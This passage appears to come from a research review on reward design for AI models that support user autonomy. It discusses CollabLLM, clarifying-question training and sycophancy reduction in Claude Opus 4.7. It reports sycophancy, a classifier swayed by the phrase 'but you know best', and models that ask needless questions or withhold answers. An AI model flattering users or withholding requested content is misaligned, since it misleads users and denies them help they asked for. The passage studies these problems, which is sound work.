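One other result is hard to explain. The system picked the cautious candidate in only 34 of the 200 dialogues, but removing it lowered the average U to 0.025, below the supervised baseline. If the other 166 choices stayed the same, the removal must have lowered U by an average of about 2.3 points in those 34 dialogues, roughly nine times the average gain.

Only one person evaluated the replies, comparing 24 pairs and preferring the new system's reply in 14. Choosing at random would favor the new system in 14 or more pairs 27% of the time.

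Manir and Oates share Heitzig and Potham's concern about people becoming dependent on an assistant, but they don't use their method of estimating what people could do without it. U depends only on how a reply reads to the scorers, so it has the same weakness as the classifier that responded to "but you know best".

Developers can also change the training examples instead of the reward. Anthropic added synthetic examples of relationship guidance to the training data for Claude Opus 4.7 after finding that Claude was often sycophantic when people asked for personal advice. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), a classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the improvement extended to other subjects. The two models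 may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new examples.

This approach addresses the most common source of distorted beliefs in *Who's in Charge?*, and has no counterpart in strict empowerment.

### Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

All these signals score a reply as soon as the model has written it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wait to see what the reply leads to. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. This simulated user has a goal, such as a particular article to write, and the candidate's reward is the average over these continuations of

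task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The forward-looking reward has three terms. The first measures task success by comparing the final product with the goal. The second penalises long conversations, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The third is another language model's score for how interactive the conversation was. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness scores a reply that writes the code at once, based on several wrong guesses, above one that first asks which options the user wants. The forward-looking reward ranks the two replies in the opposite order.

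Like empowerment, this reward depends on later states, but it requires a known goal for every training conversation.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. With simulated users, the trained model solved 13% of coding problems and 16.5% of math problems, compared with 11% and 12.5% for the prompted model. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model.

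Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from the value of a single question:

V = E[max E(U | answer)] − max E(U)

U is how good the result is for the user, each maximum is over the results the assistant could produce, and the outer average is over the answers the user might give. This is the formula for option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, except that the assistant asks the user a question instead of waiting.

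Their example is a request for an image of a family having breakfast, where the assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. Suppose each has two equally likely options, and the picture is for a furniture catalogue, so the right wood is worth 8 to the user and the right food is worth 2. Asking about the wood raises the expected value by 4, and asking about the food raises it by 1. Each answer carries 1 bit of information, so a measure in bits rates the two questions equally.

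To train on this idea, the researchers need to know what the user has left out. They take a detailed description of a photograph, split it into details, hide up to 15 of them and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description but volunteers nothing, then writes its own description. The reward is the share of hidden details that it recovers. Every detail counts equally, so the wood and the food would again be worth the same, but weighting the details by importance produced almost identical results.

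When allowed one question for each hidden detail, the trained assistant (based on Qwen3-8B) recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained model. When neither could ask questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so the improvement came from learning to ask questions rather than from guessing better.

In a study with 76 people, each participant looked at a photograph and tried to get the assistant to recreate it, answering its questions for as long as they liked. They answered 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. Similarity to the photograph rose about twice as much with the trained assistant, although both gains were small (0.016 and 0.0085 on a scale with a maximum of 1). Rounds averaged 440 seconds with the trained assistant and 534 with the untrained one. However, the trained assistant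 asked longer questions, and its dialogues averaged 267 words, compared with 194 for the untrained one.

The training covers many different descriptions, so the reward resembles the measures of average success over many goals. But the assistant succeeds by inferring the user's goal, and it does this by asking questions instead of silently observing. Users get a picture closer to what they want without necessarily getting better at making one themselves.

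The participants could look at their target throughout, whereas a tenant who hasn't decided whether to dispute a deduction has no finished description for the assistant to recover. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to people whose preferences are uncertain or still changing. They also argue that questions give people more authorship of the result, since each answer settles something the assistant would otherwise have decided. That seems right for the details the assistant asks about, though it still chooses what to ask.

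### Questions nobody needed

In theory, an assistant should ask a question only when the likely mistakes would do more harm than the delay, as Heitzig and Potham showed for requests for confirmation. Trained models have trouble learning when to stop asking. When the assistant trained by Pranav M R and colleagues could decide whether to ask another question, it usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details than when it could not. The number of questions had always been fixed during training, so the assistant had not been trained to make that decision.

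Wu and colleagues' model had the opposite problem and asked unnecessary questions. When they tested it, without further training, on questions that other researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when a question is ambiguous, the trained model does worse than the untrained one once more than about two thirds of questions are clear. Some participants in the writing study complained that the model asked for information they had already given. The interactivity term may be partly responsible, because it can reward a lively exchange even when the task doesn't need one.

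Reflection AI saw the same side effect in a much larger model. Its training included customer-service and personal-assistant tasks in which a simulated user sometimes left out information at the start, so the model had to ask for it. After training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary, unrelated conversations.

The developers responded by adding two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalises unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions, and the other penalises withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. They set the strength of each penalty according to how often the grader's flags matched human labels. The report says the unwanted questions became less common, but gives no figures.

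These penalties modify a reward that compares replies on nine qualities, including coverage, focus and tone, but none of the nine measures what the user will be able to do afterwards. The second penalty could also work against autonomy. If a user asks whether to quit their job and the model helps them think it through without giving a verdict, *HumanAgencyBench* would score the reply highly, while a grader checking for withheld content might mark it down.
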